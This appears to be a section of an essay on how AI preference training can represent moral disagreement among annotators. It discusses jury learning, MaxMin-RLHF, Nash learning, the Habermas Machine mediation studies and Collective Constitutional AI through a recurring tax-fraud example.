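Even a model that matches people's verdicts may give different reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and models judged the same 500 short moral cases and chose reasons from fixed lists for 300 of them. Three people from a pool of five judged each case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases.

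The annotators' and models' reasons differed most in cases about duties and excuses. In one, someone who should pay at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. Across these cases, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38 per cent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. The principle people named most often was keeping promises, with 27 per cent of mentions. The models cited it much less and referred more to harm, respect and justice.

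The annotators did not share many reasons with each other either. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices of principle in the duty cases overlapped by 0.27, and the models' choices overlapped with theirs almost as much, by 0.24. The leading models overlapped more with one another, by 0.48. The annotators had something like an overlapping consensus in the looser sense, while the models shared the verdicts and had a more uniform set of reasons.

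Preference training could contribute to this, because a model can learn verdicts from the comparisons and take its reasons from elsewhere. But Machidon and colleagues did not test any model before and after such training, and pretraining on similar text could also lead models to give similar reasons. The study's five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so people elsewhere might favour other principles.

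Changing the case would reveal the difference in reasons, as it would for the two annotators who both wanted the teacher to report her friend. If the sister had meanwhile found a better loan, someone who cares about promises might still condemn her brother, while someone who cares about harm might not. Machidon and colleagues did not vary their cases in this way. They also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produces its verdicts, so its answer to the changed case would be better evidence than its explanation of the original one.

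## Methods that record disagreement or build agreement

In the tax example, 51 per cent of annotators put the law first and ranked the replies A (report him), C (urge him to confess), D (give no advice), B (keep silent). The other 49 per cent put family first and ranked them B, C, D, A. The usual loss gives C the highest score, but only if the sample includes D or a similar reply. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to pooling annotators' choices, and we can work out what advice the daughter would get under several of them.

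### Keeping the camps apart

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts with a model that predicts how each annotator would judge an item. A developer then chooses a jury, and the jurors' predicted judgments determine the answer. A jury with six members from each camp would tie between reporting and silence. If the developer drew twelve annotators at random instead, the law-first camp would have a majority on about 41 per cent of juries and the family-first camp on 36 per cent, with ties on the rest. The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of jurors. Results from pooled data also depend on who the annotators are, but jury learning requires someone to choose them openly rather than relying on whoever signed up.

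Models of individual annotators have trouble with people who weren't in the training data, as Parappan and Henao point out. Their own reward model learns about groups of people who share a value. One way to find these groups is to collect the reasons annotators wrote down, turn each reason into a list of numbers, and put similar reasons together. The chance that someone in group g prefers reply a to reply b is then

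P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a, g) − r(b, g)) / u(g))),

where u(g) is larger for groups whose members choose less predictably. "Report him" can now have a high score for one group and a low score for the other. Two annotators who chose the same reply for different reasons can also end up in different groups, which ordinary preference data don't allow. But the model needs to know the group before it can score a reply. The daughter may be asking precisely because she doesn't know whether to put the law or her father first.

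Personalised reward models infer the answer from a user's earlier choices. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that use the same few reward components for all users and estimate how much each user weights them from a handful of choices. If the daughter's history suggested that she puts family first, the chatbot would tell her to keep silent. The survey warns that this could narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already think. Personalisation would also be a poor way to develop a shared moral language, because people with different standards would seldom get the same answer to argue about.

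Other researchers fit several reward models to one dataset. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive an impossibility result for representing diverse preferences with a single reward, and learn a mixture of reward models instead. They use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each part of the data belongs to and refitting each group's model.

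To find moral camps this way, a developer needs more than one choice from each person, because indifference and a split between convinced camps can produce the same single choices. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of people in a population. For example, suppose each annotator judges the father's fraud and then a very similar fraud by an uncle. People who pick at random will take the same side twice about half the time, while members of firm camps will do so nearly always.

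In 2025, Halpern and other co-authors found a method that doesn't require this sorting. They fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed win rates. Each model is consistent, and the differences between the models represent the disagreement. However, win rates don't always show who disagrees with whom. Suppose the two tax camps were equal in size. A population in which half the people ranked the replies A, B, C, D and half ranked them C, D, B, A would produce the same win rates. Half of that population thinks urging the father to confess is the best reply, but nobody in the original population does. A set of reward models could therefore match all the win rates and still misrepresent how people rank the replies.

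The developer also has to decide how the chatbot should use several reward models. It could pick one at random, which would give different daughters opposite advice. Showing each daughter the reply each model scores highest would at least let her know that people disagree.

### Changing the voting rule

Chakraborty and colleagues use their mixture to look after the group that does worst. They train the chat model, π, to

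maximise over π: the minimum over groups g of the average of r_g(reply).

*MPO* (2025) relates the MaxMin rule to the more common method of maximising a weighted sum of the groups' scores. MaxMin amounts to using whichever weights are least favourable to the chat model.

Suppose each tax camp's reward model gives its favourite reply 3, urging the father to confess 2, giving no advice 1, and the other camp's favourite 0. The rule picks urging him to confess, which gives both camps 2, whereas reporting and silence each give one camp 0. It would make the same choice if one camp had only 5 per cent of the annotators. Removing the option of giving no advice changes nothing as long as the other scores stay the same. If urging him to confess were not an option, the rule would prefer an even mixture of reporting and silence, which gives each camp an average of 1.5, to giving no advice, which gives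 each camp 1.

The rule's main drawback is that it compares one camp's scores with another's. Adding 10 to every score in the law-first model wouldn't change its predictions, but the family-first camp would then be worst off whatever the chatbot said, and the rule would choose silence. A developer therefore has to decide which outcomes are equally bad for the two camps, which the annotators' comparisons don't show. The rule also ignores group size, so if the method treats a few dozen annotators with unusual views as a group, they could have as much influence as everyone else combined.

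Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem because it doesn't use scores. It starts with a model that predicts how often people would prefer one reply to another. Training then looks for the chat model that does best against its strongest possible rival, π′:

maximise over π: the minimum over π′ of P(π's reply over π′'s reply).

The chat model usually trains against versions of itself. In the tax example, a majority prefers A to every other reply, so the model would always tell the daughter to report her father. The preferences of the other 49 per cent would have no effect on the answer, but if two people in a hundred changed sides, the model would always advise silence instead.

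| Rule | All four replies | Without D | All four replies, 51% put family first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | C | A | C |
| MaxMin, with the scores above | C | C | C |
| Nash learning | A | A | B |

Nash learning varies its reply when no single reply beats all the others. In the earlier voting cycle between reporting, urging and silence, it would give each reply a third of the time. These frequencies reflect the cycle, though any one daughter would see only one reply. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding exact copies of a reply doesn't change the result, but adding near-copies still can.

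Nash learning also does as well as any rule can on the measure that Gölz and colleagues used, the worst-case loss of average utility. Let η measure how reliably annotators choose the reply they prefer. When η is large and each annotator makes one comparison, the best achievable average utility can be up to about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves, and no rule using the same data can guarantee a smaller factor. For the usual reward model without a KL penalty, the worst-case factor is at least about η. This is a good argument for Nash learning in general, but when annotators have firm moral convictions, even the best possible guarantee may be loose.

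### Drafting a statement with a group

Under all of these rules, annotators never learn why anyone disagreed with them. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, began with people's reasons instead. They asked small groups of people in the UK to write short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model turned each group's opinions into 16 draft statements. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, given what that person had written, and a welfare function combined the predictions:

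W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

Here uᵢ is person i's predicted agreement, n is the number of people, and α sets how much the function penalises inequality. When α is 0, W is the average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest predicted agreement in the group. If three people would give one draft 7, 7 and 1, and another draft 4 each, W is higher for the first draft when α is 0 and higher for the second when α is very large.

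Group members disagreed about the question in roughly half of the rounds. In 40.8 per cent of those rounds, everyone at least somewhat agreed with a statement the system selected. The statements depended on who was in the group. When the researchers secretly left out some people's opinions, those people agreed with the statements less, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same.

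Selecting drafts by the least satisfied person's agreement instead of by average agreement made no measurable difference. Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the average already favoured statements that took the minority into account. If every draft resembles C in the tax example, the choice of voting rule has little effect on the result.

In one of their examples, two members of a group thought speed limits were mostly fine, and a third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The statement described current limits as appropriate and included calls for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speeding affects fuel use and pollution. It contained some of the third member's reasons for wanting lower limits, but not the proposal to lower them.

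### The mediation experiments

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed the system into the Habermas Machine, a mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They replaced the welfare function with a vote based on each person's predicted ranking of the drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that a welfare function makes the questionable assumption that one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's, and that it might reward people for exaggerating. The new voting rule also prevents very similar drafts from splitting the vote, so adding a poorly worded copy of a draft shouldn't change the winner, although it can under the Borda rule.

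Participants ranked the drafts themselves, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised drafts. They preferred the winning revision to the original winner 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms higher than new drafts that didn't, so the improvement wasn't only due to the extra round.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each write a statement for the others. These mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

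People's opinions also converged. The researchers measured agreement within a group as the difference between the percentages on each side of the question, and it rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read and rated one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence on rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to the machine.

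To measure how the statements treated minorities, Tessler and colleagues used a text-analysis model to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement with the question. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36, more than the minority's share of the group. But the participants themselves moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

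Most of the study's 5,734 participants came from an online recruitment platform. A separate group of 200, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. The daughter's camps may be more like the two sides of Brexit than people with moderate views on prisons, because each has a settled principle about what should take priority.

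Critics have mostly objected to the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus, so a system that optimises for it may conflict with the theory it is named after. Tessler and colleagues reply in part that a statement can describe a range of opinions instead of a single view. It is also unclear whether people would take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that used AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them any of the AI's statements, which might have made them more or less willing.

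### Asking the public for principles

The Habermas Machine writes a statement for one small group, whereas a chatbot has to answer millions of people. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried to get rules for a whole chatbot from a sample of 1,002 American adults. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals. Software then divided the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and scored each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

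score = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2).

The cut-off was effectively 0.723, so a rule with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each to pass. If the groups matched the two tax camps, "tell people to report relatives who break the law" would score close to zero, and "encourage people to be honest" would probably pass. The method finds rules that both camps accept but discards the ones that would show where they disagree.

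*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. That is partly right, because the multiplication protects a minority that forms one of the groups, but people with a distinct outlook who vote mostly like a larger group can be outvoted inside it. The same article notes that many of the principles developers have used draw on documents like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so some of their wording already comes from Stout's own example of a moral creole.

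Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias and was about equally capable. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe them positively where the other model might refuse. The researchers had no direct measure of how well it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle. A chatbot could therefore apply a rule that the public agreed on in ways that few of them would accept.

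In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that the public's principles, such as "The AI should always do the right thing", are too vague to guide a model. They propose instead that a chatbot interview each participant about a specific request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and help the participant put into words what matters in answering it. The values for this request included encouraging her to make her own choice, without imposing any other agenda, and helping her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. Participants then say which of two values is wiser for that request. Their answers form a "moral graph", in which each value links to those that people consider wiser in the same context.

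They tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had designated these people as experts.

These values are closer to Quirk's middle-level principles than "do the right thing" is, because each applies to a type of case. But they concern how to advise the girl, not whether abortion is wrong. Someone who believes abortion is killing might agree that she should talk to wiser people and expect them to tell her not to have one. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for later work, so it is also unclear how such a value would affect a chatbot's reply when the girl asks for a straight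 answer.

### From agreed wording to new cases

The voting rules and mixtures do little better than ordinary reward models on the acceptance test, because annotators can still correct the result only by making more comparisons. The mediation experiments do better, since participants criticised a statement and then preferred the version that took account of their criticisms. This is some of the most direct evidence of correction in the research on preference training and related methods. But each discussion group had at most five members, and nobody had to follow the statement afterwards.

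Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have accepted a statement because the process seemed fair, rather than because the statement expressed their own view. The same could be true of the people who called the moral graph fair. Rawls's distinction between endorsing a result and putting up with it applies to both groups.

Even so, exchanging statements is closer to Stout's account than counting choices is. Participants wrote down reasons as well as positions, the machine combined some of them into a group statement, and participants could then say what was wrong with it. This is an unusual kind of bricolage, in which a machine does the assembling and people judge the result. But the participants never spoke to one another, and Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Stout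 would probably agree, since someone who only edits a group statement doesn't have to answer an opponent.

Quirk could object that people often agree on a wording because it leaves their disagreement unresolved. Tessler and colleagues share this worry about large groups, and their 2026 paper warns that optimising for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining the statements in two further stages. People could inspect every stage, but each compromise could also remove more of the content.

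For small groups, the evidence is against the strongest version of the objection, that participants agreed only on words. Their positions on prisons and asylum moved, and would have had no reason to move otherwise. But the researchers only asked again about questions the participants had already discussed. A harder test would be to give people who had endorsed the same statement a related case that it didn't mention, and see whether they judged the case more alike than before.

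In the tax example, both camps could sincerely endorse "Urge him to confess." This advice is more than a platitude because it tells the daughter what to do when she next sees her father. But if he refuses, one camp would want her to report him and the other would want her to keep silent.
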